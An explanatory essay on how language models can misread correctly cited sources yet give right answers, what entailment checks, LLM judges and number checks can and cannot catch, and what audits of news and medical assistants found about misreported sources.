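# Correct answers from misread sources: what verification of language models can and cannot catch

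## Background: how a right source can give a wrong reading

Language models often answer questions from documents such as company accounts, clinical guidelines or web pages. Many of these answers include citations so that readers can check the source. A citation can point to the right passage even though the model misread it. The model may have mistaken last year's figure for this year's, read thousands as millions, or read "in some patients" as "in patients". Sometimes the final answer is still correct despite the error, and then neither the answer nor the citation gives readers a reason to look further.

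A passage is the source text that a model receives or retrieves and then attributes a claim to. A misreading is a claim that the model attributes to the right passage but that gets the passage's time, unit, qualifier or subject wrong. Qualifiers are words that limit a claim, such as a hedge ("may"), a condition, a population ("in adults under 65") or an exclusion. *SEVA* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims against their sources, sorts bad attributions into six types. Four are close to misreadings: an inflated or deflated number, an altered time, a specific claim made general, and one entity swapped for another. The other two are a flipped negation and the fabrication of information that isn't in the source.

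### How a model answers from documents

A model can draw on its parametric memory, which is what training left in its parameters, or on text in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents that look relevant to the question, and the software places them in the model's input for it to use in writing its answer. The model can still draw on its parametric memory when it has these documents. As van Dort and Heuss observe in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), it can produce identical text from either source.

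In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note that standard RAG gives no references unless a developer adds a mechanism for them. Of the approaches that use outside sources, 58 per cent retrieve them before writing, 18 per cent write first and then look for sources that fit, and 4 per cent search while writing. In the other 20 per cent, the user supplies the text in the prompt. When a system finds a source only after writing, the answer cannot have come from that source.

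The documentation for *Citations*, a commercial product from Anthropic, describes how the company's Claude models cite a supplied document. The software cuts the document into sentences. The model writes its answer in blocks and attaches to a block a marker for the sentence, or run of sentences, that supports it. The software then converts each marker into the quoted words and their location, given as character positions in a plain text file or page numbers in a PDF. The quotation is therefore genuine, but the model can still misread it and write a wrong claim beside it. Anthropic also advises developers who extract values field by field to check that every field has a value and a citation, since the interface guarantees neither.

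### Entailment checks and LLM judges

An output check verifies an answer using only the question, the source and the answer itself, without examining how the model produced it. Some output checks are mechanical, such as confirming that the cited document exists. Checking whether the text supports the claim is harder, and developers commonly use an entailment check or an LLM judge to do it.

An entailment check tests whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. A trained classifier usually does this. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a version in which a language model first breaks the answer into separate claims. The classifier then scores each claim against each chunk of the source, giving a probability of entailment and a probability of contradiction. The system keeps the highest value of each, and the two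 may come from different chunks.

Evidence that leaves a claim open is easy to confuse with evidence that contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia text written by a language model, illustrates the difference with founding dates. If the claim gives 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the evidence refutes the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the founding, the verdict is "insufficient", however doubtful the claim looks.

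A strict check also requires the whole claim to follow from the source. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for one such product, gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975". This sentence counts as ungrounded because the date is wrong, even though the founders are right. The product also gives the whole answer a score from 0 to 1, which roughly tracks the fraction of its claims that are supported. In one example, an answer scores 0.54 when it contains one true sentence about the film *Titanic* and another that wrongly puts Brad Pitt in the cast. A developer who looks only at the overall score has to decide how much of a passing answer may be false.

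An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer against criteria written in ordinary prose. These criteria can explicitly name kinds of misreading. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), the instructions to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, require the verdict "not supported" if any important part of the claim gets a number, time or entity wrong, or is too broad. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical claims with verbatim quotations, has its judge distinguish a claim that overstates a point in the quotation from one that adds a point the quotation doesn't contain.

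*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) tested a question-answering system on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about US company filings. The system scored 86 per cent when the judge had the reference answers and 31 per cent when the judge worked without them, as it would in real use.

Both kinds of checker make two types of mistake. A false pass, which many papers call a false positive, occurs when a check accepts an answer that is wrong or wrongly derived. A false alarm occurs when it rejects a sound one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that LLM judges have non-trivial rates of both, although most evaluation pipelines either treat the verdicts as truth or correct them with rules of thumb. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) compared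 an entailment classifier and a prompted language model with human labels on 56 pairs of claim and evidence. Each agreed with the humans 84 per cent of the time and so disagreed on about nine pairs, too few to show a pattern in the errors. To measure false passes directly, researchers insert a single known mistake, called a planted error, into a correct text and see whether the checker detects it. A process check grades the steps that led to the answer as well as the answer itself.

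### Three cases, and how they differ from invented sources

The best-known citation failure is the invented source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations hallucinated attributions and consider them relatively easy to spot. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval component, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles, and anyone who looked for the documents would find that they did not exist. In the three cases below, the document is real and contains the passage.

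In the simplest case, the model misreads the passage and the claim is wrong. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a test on professional PDF documents, found that the most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column of a table, especially one with merged cells or stacked headers. One model chose the wrong band of job tenure, and another chose the right band but reported numbers that were not in it. A model's prior knowledge can also cause a misreading. A document on machining advised against a certain type of drill bit for the job, but models recommended it anyway, in line with general practice.

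A misreading can also leave the answer correct. In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with scientific figures. They put 251 multiple-choice questions to 15 models that can read images, asked for a brief explanation with each choice, and had an LLM judge compare the explanations with human-reviewed reference records. The share of correct answers whose explanations contained at least one explicit factual error ranged from 8.42 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (16 of 190) to 56.64 per cent for Molmo2-8B, a small open model. One model chose the right option but reported a change of about −10 percentage points where the figure shows −6. A model that misreads a figure can still pick the right one of four options, so these rates may not apply to questions that ask for a value directly. Multiple choice does not explain every such case, however. *Time as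 Structure* (2026), a paper on legal deadlines, reports that a model reached the correct date because two errors cancelled out.

In the remaining case, the model misreads nothing. It answers from memory and then attaches a passage that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness, which earlier work had conflated. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model also drew the claim from that passage. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. If the model used the document, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer and only found a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization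 in RAG Citations*, put the rate of post-rationalisation at roughly one citation in seven for a small open model on questions based on Wikipedia. *VisProve* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model answered correctly from a chart but cited the prose next to it.

A misread-but-correct answer and a post-rationalised one look alike from outside, because both are true and cite a real passage that supports them. The difference is that the misreading model relied on the passage but got it wrong, while the post-rationalising model did not rely on it. By Wallat and colleagues' definition, the misreading model's citation may even count as faithful, because the passage supports the final statement and helped to cause it.

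### One passage, three misreadings

An invented line from a company's accounts makes the differences concrete:

> Revenue from continuing operations, in thousands of dollars: year to 30 June 2025, 48,200; year to 30 June 2024, 44,600.

The question is whether revenue from continuing operations exceeded $40 million in the year to June 2025. The correct reading is the 2025 figure, 48,200, multiplied by a thousand. That is $48.2 million, so the answer is yes.

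If the model reads the 2024 column by mistake, it gets $44.6 million, which is also above $40 million, and answers yes. If it uses the right column but reads thousands as millions, it gets $48.2 billion and still answers yes. It also answers yes if it gets the column and unit right but drops "from continuing operations" and concludes that the company's revenue was $48.2 million. Companies use that phrase to leave out businesses they have sold or closed, or are about to, so the line does not give the revenue of the whole company.

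The errors stay hidden because the threshold in the question is far below the correct figure. If the threshold were $45 million, reading the 2024 column would give "no" and expose the mistake, but the unit error would still give the correct "yes". If it were $50 million, the correct answer would be "no", and only the unit error would give a wrong answer.

If the question asks for the exact revenue, the model that took the wrong year answers $44.6 million and the model that took the wrong unit answers $48.2 billion, both of which are wrong. The model that dropped the qualifier answers that revenue was $48.2 million, which is the right number under the wrong label. In their figures, Lu and colleagues distinguish an accurate reading of the wrong target from a faulty reading of the right one. Taking the 2024 column is the first kind of error, and mistaking the unit is the second.

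A reader or a program can make four simple checks: whether the link opens, whether the passage is on the same topic as the claim, whether the number in the claim appears in the passage, and whether the answer matches the answer key. The table applies these checks to the three misreadings, with the numbers in each claim written in the same digits as in the passage.

| Misreading | Claim about the year to June 2025 | Link opens | Topic matches | Number appears | Matches key: "Over $40 million?" | Matches key: "How much?" |
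|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | Revenue from continuing operations was 44,600 thousand dollars | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong unit | Revenue from continuing operations was 48,200 million dollars | Pass | Pass | Pass on digits, fail on amounts | Pass | Fail |
| Dropped qualifier | Revenue was 48,200 thousand dollars | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the key holds only the number |

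A reader cannot tell the three misreadings apart by checking the link and the topic, because all three come from the right line of the right document. A citation that marks the whole sentence does not help either, because the sentence contains both years.

What a number check catches depends on how the developer builds it. Xiong and colleagues' check extracts every number from the answer and passes the answer only if each one also occurs in the evidence. A bare "yes" contains no numbers, so it passes automatically. The check also raised false alarms, for instance when the same amount appeared as "$394.3 billion" in one place and "$394,300 million" in the other. When they removed the check, the system's score without the answer key rose from 31 to 32 per cent, though so small a difference could be chance. In the revenue example, a check of this kind could reject the correct answer "$48.2 million"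 because the passage has "48,200". Converting both to dollars first would fix this and also catch the unit error. The check would still accept the 2024 figure, which is in the passage, and the figure that has lost its qualifier.

An accurate entailment check does better on the full claims in the table. The passage contradicts the wrong-year and wrong-unit claims and doesn't settle the claim about revenue as a whole, so none of them should pass. But if the model replies only "yes", the claim to test is that revenue from continuing operations exceeded $40 million in the year to June 2025. The passage supports that claim regardless of which column, unit or label the model read.

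## What a check on the answer alone can establish

Philosophers have long studied true beliefs that people reach by luck. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, describes someone who looks at a stopped clock, believing it to be running, at a moment when it happens to show the right time. The person's belief about the time is true, but Russell denies that it is knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, constructed cases in which the person also has good reasons and makes no mistake in logic. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket, so his conclusion is true although he derived it from a false premise. A model does something similar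 when it reads the wrong column of the accounts and still correctly answers "yes, over $40 million". In both cases the conclusion is weaker than the premise, so it can be true when the premise is false. However, Smith's evidence misled him, whereas the model misread accurate accounts.

### Same question, same source, same answer

Suppose two runs of a model are given the same question and source and produce the same answer, word for word, but one run read the 2025 column and the other read the 2024 column. An output check uses only the question, the source and the answer, so it cannot distinguish the two runs. A fixed rule or a trained classifier gives both the same verdict. An LLM judge's verdict may vary from one grading to the next, but its chance of accepting the answer is the same for both runs, so a majority vote over many gradings does not distinguish them either.

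A better checker does not remove this limit. A human expert with unlimited time but only those three items could establish that the source supports the claim, because she can compare the two texts. She could not establish whether the model read the source correctly, because that depends on what happened during the run, and a correct reading and a misreading can produce the same answer. She also could not tell whether the model used the source at all, so a post-rationalised answer would pass too.

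The argument holds only when the answers are identical, so a developer can make misreadings easier to catch by asking for fuller answers. "Revenue from continuing operations was $48.2 million in the year to June 2025" states the amount, the unit, the period and the label. A model that had misread any of these would probably have written something different, which a check could reject. The check can still miss a misreading, since a model can write a correct statement that played no part in producing its answer. A developer can also look beyond the output, for example by changing the figure in the source and rerunning the model to see whether the answer changes.

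### How many accepted answers rest on a misreading

Although an output check can't separate two identical answers, it can change the proportion of misreadings in a large batch. Let *m* be the share of answers that rest on a misreading, *q* the chance that a misread answer passes the check, and *a* the chance that a correctly read one passes. Out of *N* answers, *mN* rest on a misreading and *mqN* of those pass. The other (1 − *m*)*N* rest on a correct reading, and (1 − *m*)*aN* of those pass. Dividing the misread passes by all the passes gives the share of accepted answers that rest on a misreading:

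*mq* / (*mq* + (1 − *m*)*a*)

For example, if *m* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.98, a model giving 1,000 answers reads the source correctly for 900 of them, and 882 of those pass. It misreads the source for the other 100. If the questions are yes/no, a misread answer might pass half the time (*q* = 0.5), so 50 pass and make up about 5.4 per cent of the 932 accepted answers. If the questions ask for a number, a misreading almost always gives the wrong one. With *q* = 0.02, only 2 misread answers pass, about 0.2 per cent of the 884 accepted.

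The value of *q* depends on both luck and the checker's mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that a misread answer is correct anyway, and *f* the chance that the check accepts an incorrect answer. Assume also that a correct reading always gives a correct answer. Since the check can't tell how the model reached a correct answer, it accepts correct answers at the rate *a* in either case, and so:

*q* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*

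With *a* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.02, a yes/no question with *s* = 0.5 gives *q* = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. A numerical question with *s* = 0 gives *q* = 0.02. The same checker therefore produces both results above, which differ only because the questions do. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse checkers, keeping *m* at 0.10.

| Correct answers accepted (*a*) | Incorrect answers accepted (*f*) | Misread share of accepted answers, yes/no question | Misread share of accepted answers, numerical question |
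|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 98% | 2% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 30% | 6.8% | 3.3% |

A better checker helps a great deal with the numerical question and very little with the yes/no question. Even with a perfect checker, 5.3 per cent of the accepted yes/no answers come from misreadings, because those answers are correct. If the threshold in the question is so far from the true figure that every misreading gives the right answer, then *s* = 1 and *q* = *a*, and the misread share of accepted answers is 10 per cent, the same as before checking.

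Developers often see only the overall pass rate, which is 93.2 per cent in the yes/no example. A batch with half as many misreadings (*m* = 0.05) and a stricter question (*q* = 0.02) would have the same pass rate, but only about 0.1 per cent of its accepted answers would rest on a misreading. To tell these batches apart, a developer needs to estimate *q*, which requires test cases in which someone already knows that the claim misreads the source.

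### Asking several questions

Asking more yes/no questions about the same passage may catch few or no further misreadings, because a single misreading can determine all the answers. If each question let half of the misreadings through independently of the others, five questions with an error-free check would reduce *q* from 0.5 to about 0.03, and the misread share of accepted answers from 5.3 to about 0.3 per cent. But in the revenue example, a model that reads thousands as millions will correctly say that revenue exceeded $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $45 million, and those five passes are no better evidence about the unit than one. In the extreme case, half of all misreadings pass every question and the other half fail every question, so the share stays at 5.3 per cent however many questions the developer adds.

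Additional questions help when they expose different errors. A threshold of $45 million exposes the wrong column and the question "Was it below $1 billion?" exposes the wrong unit, so asking both catches an error that either would miss alone. Neither exposes the lost qualifier, because a model that dropped "from continuing operations" still has the right number and would pass any question about its size. A question that the passage can't answer would work better, such as "What was the revenue of the whole company?" A model that kept the qualifier should reply that the line doesn't give this figure, while a model that dropped it would answer $48.2 million.

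It also matters whether the model rereads the passage for each question. If it extracts a figure once and bases every answer on it, a misreading affects them all. If each question goes to a fresh run, a chance slip may not recur, and inconsistent answers would then reveal it. An error with a stable cause, such as a table with merged cells, is more likely to recur in every run. Agreement between runs is therefore better evidence against chance slips than against systematic errors.

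### What a metric counts as a pass

Two metrics with the same name may accept different answers. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote and judged the answers. One score was faithfulness, which the paper defines as whether the passages support every claim in the answer. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for the five retrieval methods. It rose to 0.978, the highest score in the study, when Bal and Puhan gave the system no passages.

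Under the paper's definition, claims with no passages to support them should have scored zero. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval, the evaluation software they used, measures faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the passages, and an answer can't contradict passages it wasn't given. They call the score without passages an artefact and recommend reading faithfulness together with answer relevancy, which measures how directly the answer addresses the question. Relevancy was 0.287 without passages and 0.658 to 0.701 with them.

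They nevertheless take the high faithfulness scores with retrieval as a sign that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, effectively suppressed hallucination. If the metric counts only contradictions, that inference is too strong. The scores suggest that the answers seldom contradicted the passages, but an answer could add unsupported claims from memory and score just as well.

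This difference in definition matters most for lost qualifiers. The revenue passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the whole company's revenue was $48.2 million, so a metric that requires support rejects the claim, while a metric that looks only for contradictions accepts it. For these errors, the choice of definition can change *q* from near zero to near one.

A metric's definition also determines which source counts. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small language model wrote research briefs with citations on 63 topics. Chaganti took each topic from a recent paper and treated that paper's references as the correct sources. The model received those references in one condition and whatever a search component found in the other. The metric counted a claim as supported if an entailment classifier gave a probability of at least 0.5 that the source the model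 cited entailed it.

With only 400 characters of each source, the model scored 0.446 using the search results and 0.367 using the correct sources. About a third of the works it cited from the search results were not on the reference list. As Chaganti points out, the metric measures only whether the model's claims match the works it chose to cite. Multiplying each score by the share of listed works that the model cited reverses the order, giving 0.179 for the search results and 0.225 for the correct sources. The original gap also disappeared with 1,500 characters of each source, when the scores were 0.581 and 0.580. A reference list is an imperfect standard, since a work outside it may be a good source. Still, a figure read correctly from last year's annual report would pass this kind of metric even if the question was about this year.

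### Whether a supported claim is enough

A user might reasonably object that none of this matters. She wanted to know whether revenue exceeded $40 million, and the source supports "yes", so which column the model read makes no difference to her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces this objection to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge. The entry also gives a modern version from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A reliable coffee machine is valuable because it is likely to make good coffee, but a good cup from it is worth no more than an equally good cup from an unreliable machine.

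For a single question, the illustrative figures support the objection. Of the 932 yes/no answers that pass, 50 rest on a misreading, but 49 of those 50 are correct. A user who relies on one accepted answer has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

The case against checking only the answer rests on what the user does next. Olsson (2011), in *The Value of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher David Armstrong's 1973 reply that someone with a merely true belief was right this time but is likely to be wrong in a similar situation. Suppose the user then asks for the exact revenue and the model uses the figure it already extracted. If the misreadings concern the year or the unit, all 50 follow-up answers based on them will be wrong. The error rate among answers that passed the first check rises from 0.1 to 5.4 per cent, a risk the first check did not reveal.

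Armstrong accepted that his distinction has almost no point if the situation is very unlikely to recur. For language models, his reply also requires the misreading, or its cause, to persist. If the model rereads the passage each time and its errors are random, a misreading that happens to give the right answer is no more likely than a correct reading to be followed by a failure. His reply is therefore strong for software that extracts the same field from thousands of similar filings, or stores a figure for later use, but weak for a one-off question that nothing else depends on.

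Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, sides with the objection. He denies that knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it, and argues that the opposite view confuses expected value with value itself. If an answer is certain to be correct, knowing how the model read the passage adds nothing to the answer's value. But users seldom have that certainty. In the yes/no example, an accepted answer is always right if it rests on a correct reading, and right 98 per cent of the time if it rests on a misreading. Information about the reading would therefore slightly improve the user's estimate of whether the answer is correct.

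Users may also have to defend an answer to other people. Mark Kaplan argued in a 1985 article that ruling out Gettier's cases does nothing to advance inquiry. Olsson replies that someone who spots a false premise can still criticise the argument, even if its conclusion is true. An analyst who misreads revenue as $44.6 million and infers that it exceeded $40 million has reached the right conclusion, but anyone who checks the accounts can reject her reasoning.

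How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gettier cases as peculiar and presumably rare. Similar cases may be more common in language models, since Lu and colleagues found factual errors in the explanations for many correct answers about scientific figures. But an error in the explanation isn't necessarily the misreading that produced the answer.

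## Audits of assistants in use

The calculations above used an invented misreading rate of one in ten. Audits offer some evidence about the real rate. An auditor compares a working assistant's answers to ordinary questions with the sources it names. Few readers do this themselves. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a Reuters Institute survey found that 4 per cent of respondents in 27 markets always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The survey figure covers all respondents, so the rate among regular chatbot users may be higher.

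### News answers graded by journalists

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. It involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organisers picked 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and favoured those on which most of the broadcasters had published something. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and instructed the assistants to use its own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants from their websites lifted the block for the test.

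A team of 271 journalists then graded 2,709 answers to these questions, and another 353 to questions that individual broadcasters had added, without knowing which assistant had written each answer. They rated each one on its accuracy (including any direct quotes), its sourcing, its separation of fact from opinion, its context, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day it was given, so an assistant was not marked down if a death toll rose a week later. Staff at each broadcaster then checked that there was clear evidence for every issue rated significant.

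Of the 2,709 answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31 per cent, significant inaccuracies 20 per cent and a serious lack of context 14 per cent. One answer could have several of these faults.

The 31 per cent includes answers that cite a page that does not contain the claim, answers that give no source, and answers that credit a broadcaster in a way nobody can verify, so it does not measure how often assistants misread sources. Gemini wrote 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing problem, and 42 per cent of its answers had no link to any specific page. Of the other three assistants' answers, 18 per cent had a significant sourcing problem.

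The accuracy figure also depends partly on who graded the answers. The share of answers with a significant inaccuracy was 8 per cent at one broadcaster and 40 per cent at another. Each graded only about 120 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. The EBU suggests that the assistants may handle some languages less well or find fewer sources in them, and that some journalists probably graded more strictly than others.

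The study has no human baseline either. The organisers did not grade their own articles in the same way, although they accept that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this type. The results therefore can't show how much worse the assistants did than a journalist summarising the same material would have.

The BBC had run a similar test by itself in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31 to 25 per cent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the smaller drop could be due to chance. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

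### Real sources, wrong readings

Many of the published cases involve errors about time. Asked about bird flu, Copilot told the BBC that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been accurate when it came out, and the error was repeating it in the present tense. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the result from 2024, although the country had voted again the month before. ChatGPT got the order of two events wrong. It claimed that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the exoneration of Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The journalist who graded the answer thought this was unfair to the police and would have led to a complaint.

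Correct numbers can mislead when an answer drops a qualifier. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer implies a share of 11 per cent instead of 86 per cent. A check that looks for each number in the source would pass the claim, because 25 and 219 both appear there. An accurate entailment check should reject it, because according to the source the researchers analysed only 29 events.

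Copilot described NATO membership as the best security guarantee in modern history without attributing the claim to anyone. Its source was an interview in which a Czech politician gave that as his opinion.

In other cases the assistant got the subject wrong. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributes the words to his economic affairs minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House document it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

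Perplexity found nothing in the Georgian broadcaster's coverage about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. It mistakenly treated the absence of a statement as a denial.

### What share the grading can assign to misreading

The journalists had no category for misreading, but one follow-up question comes close. When they found a significant inaccuracy, they recorded whether the answer had cited their own organisation's content and reproduced it inaccurately. They answered yes for 288 of the 2,709 answers, or 10.6 per cent. That is about three-fifths of the 464 answers with a significant factual inaccuracy, not counting the separate question about direct quotes.

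The table compares the assistants. Its last column includes only the answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's content, since the other answers could not misreport it.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Answers that misreported the broadcaster's content | Share of answers using that content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 61 | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 77 | 14% |
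| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 67 | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 83 | 13% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing, but it misreported the broadcasters about as often as the others. Perplexity had the best overall score but did no better on this measure. A developer who chose an assistant for its citations would therefore not have got one that represented its sources more accurately. However, Gemini's misreporting rate may be somewhat understated, because it often named a broadcaster without linking to an article, so the journalists had nothing to check the claim against.

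Counting altered or invented quotations as well raises the share to 15 per cent of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content. But some of these errors are not misreadings. When Perplexity wrote that surrogacy is illegal in Czechia "according to Czech Radio", it linked to no Czech Radio page and may not have read one. The count also misses some misreadings. The journalists were asked only about the broadcaster's own content, which excludes the White House document on tariffs, and they left out errors they considered minor. The EBU presents the claim about 219 weather events as a lack of context, not as an inaccuracy. One answer in ten is thus a reasonable guide to how often these assistants seriously misreported the broadcaster they were citing, but they may have misread sources more or less often than that.

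### Audits since 2025

The assistants in the study are now well out of date; ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for rules on how AI companies treat news. No later round with the same design appears to have come out by then.

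Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran a newer audit in the summer of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact researchers put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks, which would make about 7,700 answers. The chatbots usually answered correctly, but one of the errors shows in detail how a wrong period can get into an answer.

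On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both source figures and the subtraction are correct, but the total includes people who arrived on 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August. Checking whether the number appears in the source would not help much, because it would reject 12,210 but could also reject the correct figure if the source gave no total for the half-year.

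Asking every day also showed that some answers changed. Several models correctly said on some days that England's women had last won a major football trophy in 2025, but said 2022 on other days. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, the rate before it rose to £9.95 in June 2025. A single round of questions might have recorded either model's correct answer or its outdated one.

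ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles. After 16 months and almost 89,700 messages, the team reported that the chatbot did best when a question named a topic, a place and a period. With more general questions, it was more likely to draw on articles from a period the user did not have in mind. The team also replaced its first model, the fastest available, with a slower one because the first left out details from the articles. This is the operators' own account, not a graded test, but it suggests that some answers cover the wrong period because the wrong articles were selected before the model read anything.

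### Medical evidence about the wrong drug

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that a valid link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even for models that retrieved documents. It adds that a source may support a claim and still be unsuitable for the user, for instance because it is out of date or studied a different population.

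*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines a failure in which a user asks about one drug and the system presents clinical evidence about another drug as if it concerned the first. The documents are real and contain the findings, so the answer can pass checks for hallucination, faithfulness and genuine citations.

In an invented example, a user asks how well drug X works, and the system retrieves a trial in which 42 per cent of patients responded to drug Y. Under the heading "Drug X", the answer includes the sentence "In a clinical trial, 42 per cent of patients responded." A checker that compares only that sentence with the trial report will find it fully supported, because the mistake is in placing it under that heading. An output check could still catch the error, since the question, the source and the answer together show that the drugs differ.

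Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that made controlled changes to several conditions. Under the hardest conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8 per cent for the best model to 87 per cent for the worst. Models with extra medical or biomedical training did not do better as a group, and one reached 86.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. These rates show how badly a model can fail when test conditions encourage the error, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

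In one audit, researchers tested a deployed system on 740 pairs of a drug and a disease. The system attached evidence to the wrong drug in 7.8 per cent of cases, or about 58 pairs. The rate was 13.6 per cent for recently approved drugs. A likely reason is that less has been published about new drugs, so the search component returns more documents about older, related ones, but the higher rate alone does not establish this. A system with a different search component could do much better or worse.

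The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. They removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but they still failed, and every remaining failure was a confabulation, meaning that the model made up the evidence. In both conditions, the underlying problem seems to have been that the models answered questions without the evidence they needed. They used findings about a similar drug when the documents contained them and invented findings otherwise. A developer who filters out documents about similar drugs may therefore replace one error with another. That could still be worthwhile, because a check against the source is more likely to catch an invented finding than a real finding about the wrong drug.

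A more direct remedy is to check whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Caruzzo and colleagues built such a check and compared its results with human labels. It caught 98.7 per cent of the deceptively grounded answers, and 97.0 per cent of the answers it flagged were faulty. The researchers report that no existing evaluation framework includes this kind of check.

The first of those rates should hold for other batches of similar answers, but the second depends on how common the fault is. If half the answers in a test batch had the fault and 97 per cent of the flagged answers were faulty, the check would have wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the sound ones. In a batch where only 7.8 per cent of answers had the fault, the same check would flag about 77 faulty answers and 28 sound ones in every thousand, so only 73 per cent of its warnings would be right. The check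 would still be useful, but someone would have to review its warnings. It would also miss answers that have the right drug but the wrong dose, year or patient group.

### Causes and lucky answers

Output checks, like those the journalists made in the EBU study, can establish that an answer misreports its source but not why. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants in the study answered that he was still Pope. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which had nothing to do with the question, so it may have answered from memory. Gemini gave no source. Copilot cited the Wikipedia article on Francis and added in the same answer that he had died on 21 April. Better search results might have corrected ChatGPT but would not have helped Copilot, which had already reported the death.

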